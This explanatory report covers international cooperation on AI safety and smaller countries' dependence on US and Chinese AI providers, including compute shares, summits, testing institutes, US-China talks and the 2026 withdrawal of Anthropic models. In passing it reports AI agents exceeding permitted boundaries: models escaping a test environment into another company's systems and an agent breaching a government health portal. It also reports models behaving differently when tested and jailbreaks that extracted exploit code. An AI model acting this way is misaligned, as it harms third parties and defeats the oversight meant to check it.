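# International cooperation on AI safety and how smaller countries can avoid dependence on foreign AI providers

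## Why most countries depend on AI made elsewhere

International cooperation on AI safety is the effort by governments, companies and scientists in different countries to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Most of the governments involved also worry about depending on foreign suppliers. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of the most capable systems, so every other country has to import them, and a foreign supplier can raise the price, attach conditions or stop the supply. Both problems arise from who builds the technology, and a policy that eases one can make the other worse.

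### From chips to a service

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write software, translate a contract and answer a medical question, whereas older AI products did a single job such as spotting fraudulent card payments. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), an analysis of what happens when a government restricts frontier models, gives Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok as examples. Because the most capable systems keep changing, lawmakers tend to use a proxy. California's Senate Bill 53 counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. One H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of measurement, performs about 10¹⁵ such operations a second and would need some three thousand years to reach that total, so developers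 use tens of thousands of chips at once.

*What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes the long supply chain behind those chips. A few companies design them. Nvidia is the largest, and its products made up about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design AI chips. Most designers send their blueprints to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. Two South Korean firms and one American firm make most of the fast memory that goes into each chip. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that etch the finest features. Huawei has to use a separate supply chain because American export controls (rules that require a licence before goods, software or technology go to foreigners) restrict its access to TSMC. Several of the steps that depend on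 only a few companies therefore take place outside both the United States and China. This gives countries such as the Netherlands and South Korea some influence over the supply of chips, but it does not give them a frontier model.

Five American cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's compute, the computing power of AI chips, at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that even OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

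Training uses compute to produce a model. In pre-training, the developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through the system and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it has learned the general patterns in the data. Post-training then refines the model for particular tasks and standards of behaviour. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run it without repeating the training.

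Models also acquire their dangerous abilities during training, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out. Every product built on a model inherits them. In the paper's example, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, but the images may appear in any country the model reaches. A government that regulates only the apps on its own market therefore acts after the important decisions have been made.

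The last step is inference, which means running the trained model to answer requests. It is also expensive, and took up roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Usually the developer keeps the weights and sells access over the internet. A hospital in Portugal, for example, sends a question to a data centre and receives the model's answer without ever having a copy of the model. This kind of access, through a programming interface, was the most common form of release in 2025, covering 45 of the 95 models that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) sorts by type of access.

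Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish the weights instead. Anyone may download and run these open-weight models. The developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, but it can decline to publish the next version.

### How concentrated the industry is

Accounts written in 2026 commonly give the United States 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. These figures go back to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which found that the United States had about 75%, and China 15%, of the total performance in its own dataset of large AI machines. Haag (2025), in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a note for the US Federal Reserve, used Epoch AI data up to July 2025 and found shares of 74%, 14% and 4.8%. According to the note, the underlying data cover only an estimated 10–20% of world capacity, and the Chinese figures are unreliable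 because Beijing keeps much of its build-out secret.

In October 2026, Epoch AI began publishing broader estimates of national shares, based on customs records. They put 72% of AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. That leaves around 18% for all other countries, compared with 10% in the older dataset. China's share is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The order of the countries stays the same after these corrections.

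Counts of AI chips by location may overstate how much computing power most countries control, because the country that hosts a chip does not necessarily control it. For example, Epoch AI lists a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati firm G42 is to build and then operate with several American companies. Governments also launch projects to gain sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can run, inspect and govern without a foreign party's permission. A country can have more or less of this independence, and these projects often still rely on foreign companies. *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), an index from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds Nvidia chips in 45% of the infrastructure projects it tracks.

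At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, by Epoch AI's median estimate. That is about a tenth of the world's AI compute, which Stanford HAI puts at 17.1 million H100 equivalents. The datasets do not match exactly, but OpenAI was probably using more compute than the whole EU hosts.

Models are as concentrated as chips. Of the notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, 50 came from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, while Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong produced one each. OpenAI alone released 19. Companies made 87 of the year's notable models and universities made one, so a government looking for a public alternative will not find it at a university. Epoch AI's curators pick the models by hand for technical advances, historical significance or citations, and the list assigns countries by the authors' affiliations,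 so it measures activity better than quality.

Schwab and colleagues looked for AI developers above California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China, including the EU. Using third-party estimates, they found none as of 30 July 2026. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada came closest.

### Producer states, middle powers and small states

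Woodward and Rogoyski call the countries that host frontier developers producer states, which in practice means the United States and China. All other countries are dependent states, to varying degrees. The distinction depends on legal authority over the developers rather than ownership of the models. The US government can give orders to the companies that own Claude and ChatGPT, an authority the French and Kenyan governments lack.

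Countries that depend on foreign AI differ considerably in what they can do about it, and the terms used to describe them are disputed. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a "middle power" is. They have considered military and material strength, regional influence, conduct in international bodies and how a state describes itself. Writers on AI use the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China, but Schwab and colleagues argue that wealth is the wrong criterion. Among the jurisdictions they sampled, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several members of the G7. Schwab and colleagues instead define a middle power as a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how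 companies deploy their models.

It is useful to define a middle power by what it can get others to do. In this sense, a middle power is a dependent state with enough market, industry or influence to affect the terms on which it gets AI. Canada and Japan qualify, and so does the EU when its members act together. A small state is a dependent state with little influence of its own, however rich it may be. Highly skilled countries can be dependent too. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per head in the world, but they still get their frontier models from abroad.

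### Unsafe AI and domination

Two different things can go wrong for a country in this position, and public debate often runs them together.

One risk is that the AI itself does harm, for example when people misuse it. In November 2025 the American company Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had tricked the company's coding agent into running an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, including companies and government bodies. The AI did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded.

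AI can also cause harm by accident. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards, had broken out of a test environment the company believed was isolated and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the models were pursuing the goal their operators had set, and that the operators had failed to enforce any boundary. They reject the view, common in the press, that the AI had gone rogue.

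The gravest possibility is that people lose control of an AI system that resists correction or shutdown. This has not happened, but some of the evidence is worrying. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led more than a hundred experts in reviewing the science for governments. According to the report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A model that behaves well only when tested could pass every check a government makes.

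The other danger is domination, in which a state or company uses its control over AI to dictate terms to those who need it. Woodward and Rogoyski explain how this works using research by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on financial messaging and the internet. A state at the hub of a network can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch the traffic that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. AI sold over the internet makes both possible, since every request from a foreign ministry or a bank travels to the supplier's machines.

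A supplier can gain leverage without cutting anyone off, because a customer with no alternative will consider that risk when negotiating over other matters. *Capability club*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the United States has already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain, one of its closest allies.

A company can exert the same pressure for commercial reasons. It may raise prices, retire a model or leave a market that is no longer profitable, and it answers to its shareholders and creditors before any foreign customer. It may also run out of money, a real risk in an industry whose borrowing far exceeds its earnings.

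Foreign suppliers gain power over countries that depend on their AI, but unsafe AI can harm even people who never chose to use it. A country that used no AI would have little to fear from a supplier's threats, though hackers using AI could still shut down its hospitals. A supplier could use even a perfectly safe model to coerce other countries, perhaps more effectively than an unsafe one, because more people would come to rely on it.

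The two dangers make each other worse. A government that cannot inspect a model has to take the developer's word for its safety, and developers are disclosing less. They released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code. Among the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues studied, they found none outside the EU that legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated. If the country cannot replace the model either, an unfavourable judgement would be of little use, because the country would have to keep using the system or do without.

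A government can also cut other countries off from AI for safety reasons. In June 2026, an American order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide, reportedly because there was a way around their safety guardrails. The concern may have been sound, but a dependent state has no good way to check, and it loses the tool for defending its own networks whether the reason is sincere or a pretext.

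A country can reduce its dependence by running an open-weight model on its own chips, where a foreign provider cannot shut it off, but a provider cannot shut off a copy downloaded by a criminal either. When the British and American government institutes that test AI for dangerous abilities examined the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. It was less capable of such attacks than the best closed models, completing a simulated break-in to a corporate network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the closed models when their safeguards were switched off. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that this gap is real but narrowing.

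There are four competing views on what the rest of the world should do. The first is that every state, including the United States and China, should accept common limits on the most dangerous AI and let others check that it keeps them. The second is that willing countries should form a coalition without the superpowers, set shared rules now, and use their combined markets and industries to make developers follow them. Supporters of the third view expect dependence to last, so they want producer states and companies to make binding promises not to withdraw a model without agreed grounds, notice or remedy. Supporters of the fourth want countries to build their own AI or share in a joint system, arguing that only countries that do so can be sure of keeping access to AI.

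## The cooperation on AI safety that already exists

All four proposals build on arrangements that governments already have. Since 2019 governments have agreed on principles, commissioned a scientific report, linked their testing bodies, opened a treaty for signature and held summits. In 2026 the United States and China began discussing AI accidents. Nearly all of this cooperation is voluntary. It has helped officials agree on what the risks are, but no international body can stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model.

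### Shared science

The *International AI Safety Report* came out of the first AI summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments at the summit wanted a common account of the evidence and asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, to lead the work. His team published an interim version in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. About thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich market economies) nominate advisers who comment on the drafts, but Bengio's team decides what goes in.

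Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. This is slow and lets a reluctant government soften a sentence, but a government that has approved the wording cannot easily disown it later. Bengio's team does not need line-by-line approval, so it can write more freely and publish every year. However, a government can more easily withdraw its support. The United States backed the first edition of the team's report but not the second.

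The report reviews published research and does not test models or recommend policies. One of its findings, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026), is that gaps in risk management could lead to harm as AI improves. Policy advisers and advocates met at the British High Commission in Ottawa in June 2026 to discuss the report, and much of the conversation was about how little Canada could do with it. One adviser said that if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada does not have the right chips to make such a demand. A Canadian minister can use the report to learn what might go wrong with a model built in California, but has no way to get the model changed.

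The UN has its own scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its forty members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Members serve as individuals for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Their job is to summarize the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects each year, excluding military uses. They published a first brief in September 2026. The Assembly also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments can discuss the panel's work. It chose Geneva for the first meeting, in July 2026, and New York for the second, in 2027.

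The panel covers much of the same ground as Bengio's report, and Bengio is a member of both groups. The panel has more standing because every UN member could vote on it, including the many countries that were never invited to nominate an adviser to Bengio. Both groups can only assess what researchers and companies choose to publish, and developers are publishing less about how they train their models.

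### Shared testing

The British and American bodies that examined Kimi K3 are AI safety institutes, which also study safeguards. Britain opened the first in November 2023, and the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea followed. In November 2024 ten members, not including China, launched an international network in San Francisco: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

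Britain and the United States have since dropped the word "safety" from the names of their institutes, which are now the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the members also dropped it from the network's name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates the network. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, who runs meetings between governments and AI companies, counts the network among the "positive early signs".

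The members have carried out several joint tests. In one, led by Singapore's institute, they examined whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in other languages. They tested two open-weight models using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The test covered five kinds of harm: invasion of privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, breaches of intellectual property, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The ten languages included some with a great deal of training text, such as English, French and Mandarin, and some with much less, such as Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi.

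After the institutes ran the prompts through both models, a separate language model and human reviewers each judged whether the responses were acceptable. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm. The automated judge sometimes disagreed with the human reviewers, which matters because automated grading is what makes testing on this scale practical. Some of the problems came from the test itself. A literal translation can lose the cultural detail that makes a request harmful, and the reviewers needed clearer instructions.

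A developer in California has little commercial reason to check its safeguards in Kiswahili, so this testing would otherwise go undone. The exercise also gave Kenya a part in testing that it could not easily have paid for alone. A later exercise tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer. Singapore led the work on data leaks and fraud, and Britain led the work on hacking.

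However, the choice of open-weight models points to a limit on the network, which has no right to examine a closed model before or after its release. A bad result also has no automatic consequence. The institutes can publish it and warn their governments, but the developer can keep selling the model.

### Shared principles and the summits

The oldest agreed text is the OECD's AI principles, which governments adopted in May 2019 and updated in 2024. They call for AI that respects human rights, is reliable and secure, is transparent about how it reaches its results, and has somebody accountable for it. The G20 group of large economies, whose members include China, India and Russia, drew on them for its own non-binding principles a few weeks later.

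Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, read 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that none used the language of race, rivalry or competition about AI governance. He concludes that governments have deliberately kept their cooperation on AI separate from their other disputes. That reading is generous, because diplomats write these texts so that every member can sign and leave out words that rivals would fight over. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, during the period Turobov studied.

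Turobov also points out that the G20 documents cover workers, education and the accountability of algorithms but hardly address who owns AI, who profits from it and how much market power a few companies have. These questions matter a great deal to states that depend on foreign AI providers.

The United States stayed away from the G20 leaders' summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 and declined to join its declaration, a non-binding text that links AI to economic development. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* argues that the American absence was a mistake, because norms tend to last and a country that helps write none of them may end up following other people's. Events since have not supported this. In June 2026 an American order was enough to take two Anthropic models off the market worldwide, and no G20 text gave other members a say in it. The United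 States hosts the G20 in 2026 and Britain takes over in 2027, when it hopes to secure a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI.

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 group of rich democracies began the Hiroshima process, which produced a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Under the code, companies are asked to test models before and after release, protect model weights from theft, and share information about incidents. Since 2025 the OECD has collected and published companies' reports on how they follow the code. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Companies decide whether to report and how much to reveal, and the OECD does not check their answers.

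The AI summits have brought in more countries than any of these groups, apart from the UN.

| Summit | What governments agreed | What companies or others added |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm | Work began on Bengio's scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU agreed to link their safety institutes | 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks |
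| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; the United States and Britain refused | Donors founded a fund for public-interest AI |
| Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on sharing AI's benefits | Companies promised to share data on AI use and to test models in more languages |
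| Geneva, June 2027 | Still to come | |

As the meetings grew, their subject widened from catastrophic risk to jobs, energy and development. Poorer countries had good reason to want the wider agenda, since hospitals with no AI at all have more immediate problems than the risk of a rogue model. But frontier developers made their most demanding commitments at the small meeting in Seoul. Companies there promised to set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below an acceptable level.

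The Seoul commitments left each company to choose its own risk thresholds. According to Miailhe, nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set them, but there is no common benchmark, and companies move their thresholds because they fear falling behind competitors. Two companies could therefore both keep their commitments while treating equally dangerous models quite differently.

### A binding treaty

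The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, produced the first binding treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and governments outside Europe can join. The ten signatories on the first day included the United States, Britain, the EU, Israel and Norway. Canada, Japan and Switzerland signed in 2025.

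Signing the convention only declares an intention to join. The convention binds a country once that country ratifies it, and takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified, including at least three members of the Council. The United States signed under President Biden, but its signature places no duties on American developers unless it ratifies.

Countries that join must ensure their public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. People should be able to find out when AI has played a part in a decision that seriously affects them, and to challenge that decision. Governments must assess the risks of AI systems and consider whether to ban some uses. Each country reports on its progress to a conference of all the parties, which can discuss the report but cannot impose a penalty.

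These rules could help a person who loses a welfare payment because of a faulty algorithm, but they do much less about frontier models. Each government can choose how to deal with private companies, and does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security. The convention does not cover defence at all, and it does not stop one party from cutting off another's access to AI.

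### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed technological risks and global governance, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, which reproduces a Chinese state radio report. That November, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They set up no way to verify this, but it was the first limit on AI that both countries had accepted, and it addressed a danger both would face whichever of them led in AI.

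Talks resumed under President Trump. Beijing confirmed a formal dialogue after his visit to China in May 2026, and both countries were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The first session took place in September as part of the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it. Because these officials also negotiate tariffs, AI safety has access to the top of both governments but is tied to the state of the trade talks.

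Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and agreed to create a separate channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI and does not refer to systems that exceed the best humans. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, matches the American account of the dialogue and the channel but keeps the term "artificial intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

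The United States and China left the details of their communication channel for AI incidents to be settled later. The announcement gave no starting date and did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each country would pass on, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* asked specialists what the two countries would need to warn each other about AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to require their own large AI companies to report serious incidents, so that the governments would know about them. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and assign technical staff to the job. He said a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into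 computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

The channel would be most useful in the first hours of such an event. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese network, officials in Beijing would have to guess whether the attack was deliberate, and a prompt call might stop them from retaliating. The call would also reveal something about what the company was building and how its safeguards had failed, so Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both governments can protect sensitive information.

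No other countries are part of the September agreement. VOA also reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Nothing in the agreement would require the United States to warn Australia, an ally, about an incident like that.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, China. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons.

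It is hard to say how firm the agreement is. It appears in no written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The official Chinese account, relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control but does not mention military operations. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech site Volný, raises the question of whether a commander could approve an entire operation in advance and leave the individual strikes to a machine, or would have to confirm every strike. Both would satisfy Bessent's wording, but only the second would keep a person in charge of each decision to kill.

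Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, though he had said in September that he was reluctant to add any. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same briefing he threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad, which is bad news for countries such as the United Arab Emirates that are counting on those data centres. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

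*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, gave 27 November as the date for the next round of the US-China AI dialogue. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so each government hesitates to reveal anything that might help the other. Accidents are easier to discuss than limits, because a country can warn its rival about an accident without slowing down its own companies.

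### Partnerships around the two producer states

Britain has the closest working relationship with the American testers. The two governments agreed in April 2024 that their institutes would share methods and test models together, and later that year the institutes jointly examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Kimi K3 test followed in July 2026, and the two governments agreed a further partnership in September. This cooperation lets British officials see more of a closed model than officials from any other foreign government can, but their access still depends on the developer's consent and on good relations with Washington.

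The United States has also gathered a larger group to protect AI technology. etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026) reported that it signed a declaration in San Francisco in November 2026 with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories promised to protect the goods, software and knowledge behind AI that would give an adversary a substantial military or intelligence advantage if stolen. A planned working group will cover AI security and resilience, among other subjects. Qatar and Singapore are small countries, but they may have been included because they bring money, energy or a place in the chip trade.

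China's foreign ministry criticised the declaration as an exclusive "small circle", but China has been gathering partners too. Xi promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies in November 2025. It could set rules and might have its headquarters in Shanghai, according to Liberal.gr's *Ο Σι Τζινπίνγκ θέλει η Κίνα να αποτελέσει «αντίβαρο»* (2025). In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 mostly poorer countries (Asia Times, 2026). Joining either group gives a country some access to a producer state, but having two groups may make it harder for the whole world to agree on one set of safety rules.

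### Regional bodies

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary guide to AI governance for companies in 2024 and later extended it to generative AI. In October 2025 the members' leaders agreed to set up an ASEAN AI Safety Network so that countries with few specialists could share their expertise, but neither the guide nor the network creates a regional regulator.

The African Union adopted a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The strategy, which is not binding, encourages the union's 55 member states to write national strategies, train people, build data centres and protect their citizens from harmful uses of AI. An older African Union convention on cybersecurity and data protection, in force since 2023, binds the countries that have ratified it but predates frontier models.

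Common rules could help these regions because a developer would have one set of requirements to meet for a large market, and might take a request from all of Southeast Asia more seriously than one from Laos. A commentary in Global Times (2026), by a researcher at a Beijing institute for international relations, welcomes such regional rules as a complement to the American–Chinese dialogue but warns that strict ones could become trade barriers. The warning serves China's interest in selling AI in the region, but the problem is real, because rules that drove out either country's suppliers would leave buyers more dependent on the other's.

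### Duties, inspection and seats

No worldwide rule requires a frontier developer to test a model, report an accident or delay a release. The Seoul promises and the Hiroshima code are voluntary, and the Council of Europe convention leaves each government to decide how to treat companies. The EU's AI Act does impose duties, but only on developers who sell in the EU. National reporting of accidents is also patchy. In October 2026 the British government, which has done more than most to organise cooperation on AI safety, was still considering whether to make companies report serious incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

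No international official has the right to enter a laboratory, look at a training run or demand a copy of a model's weights. Miailhe argues that governments need independent assessment of dangerous abilities, joint monitoring of incidents, and checks against secret development. The testing network does some of the assessment, with the models it can get. The American–Chinese channel could become a first step toward joint monitoring. Nobody is checking for secret development, and the existing bodies lack the staff and legal authority to do it.

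Small states are best represented in the forums that decide the least. Every country can attend the UN's Global Dialogue, but it cannot make binding decisions. Most countries are outside the G7, the G20 and the testing network, and only two governments take part in the talks that could change how the leading companies behave. In September 2026 Norway and Finland led a group of twenty countries and the EU in calling for control of frontier models, partly to be heard in discussions that the producer states were holding without them.

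Miailhe nevertheless thinks voluntary steps can lead to binding ones, citing the ozone layer as his example. In the 1985 Vienna Convention, governments agreed only on definitions and a forum for comparing data, with no limits on the chemicals that destroy ozone. Scientists announced the discovery of the ozone hole seven weeks later, and in 1987 governments used the convention's framework to agree on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol.

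The example modestly supports the present arrangements. Governments that already share terms, test methods and a way to report incidents could respond more quickly if an AI disaster changed the politics. But scientists could measure the ozone hole, whereas people still argue over how to interpret the most serious AI incidents. The chemical industry also found substitutes to sell, while an AI company that holds back a model gives up its lead and has no substitute to offer. The government that hosts the company may share its reluctance to hold back. "United States of America is not going to be putting on brakes," Trump told reporters after the September summit.

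## How access to foreign AI can be cut off

In June, the Trump administration had two American models withdrawn in a single evening, three months before Trump ruled out slowing American AI. This is the best-documented case of countries losing access to foreign AI, but governments and companies can also cut customers off in several other ways.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic announced a model called Mythos on 7 April 2026. The company considered it so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it allowed only selected customers to use it, as Gillies and Ma reported in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026). These customers joined Project Glasswing, where they used the model to find weaknesses in their systems before attackers did. On 9 June, Anthropic released two products built on one newer model. Anyone could use Claude Fable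 5, which had strong safeguards against hacking, but only a small number of Glasswing partners could use Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Senior officials in Washington learned of the finding.

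Accounts of what happened next conflict. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that the company refused. According to IAPP, a senior official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of pleading. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) cites reports of a ninety-minute ultimatum based on evidence that the government did not disclose.

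On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and breaking it could bring criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept running.

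Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models could reach military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no details of the threat. Anthropic learned about the jailbreak only from conversations with officials. It replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company argued that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that the flaws it found were minor and already known. It added that if every company had to recall a model over a narrow jailbreak, almost all new releases would stop.

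Most of the public evidence supports Anthropic's account, though the company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. Every other model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the order. Christakis also cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document that prompted the alarm misleading. The jailbreak was real, but withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep foreign spies from getting exploit code, since they could use a Chinese model.

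Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners, which were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide from 1 July. Anthropic was still working with the government on when Glasswing partners abroad could use Mythos 5 again.

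To settle the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It promised the US government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for the tests. The published terms include nothing similar for any other government.

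### Why lawyers found the order new

The Commerce Department can send a single company a private letter requiring a licence for something it already sells. It had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick's letter rested on two legal grounds. The first was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An expert quoted by The Straits Times said the department had never used this power before. The second was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when a product might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), noted that nobody had previously used that regulation to restrict all foreigners, regardless of country or purpose.

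Lawyers also asked whether Anthropic had exported anything. Somebody in Toronto who uses Fable 5 gets its answers but not its weights. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export, and businesses had relied on that advice since.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might defend its position. Officials might argue that access to the service gives away the technology, because a rival could send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The essay finds this argument weak because the regulations on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the original source code.

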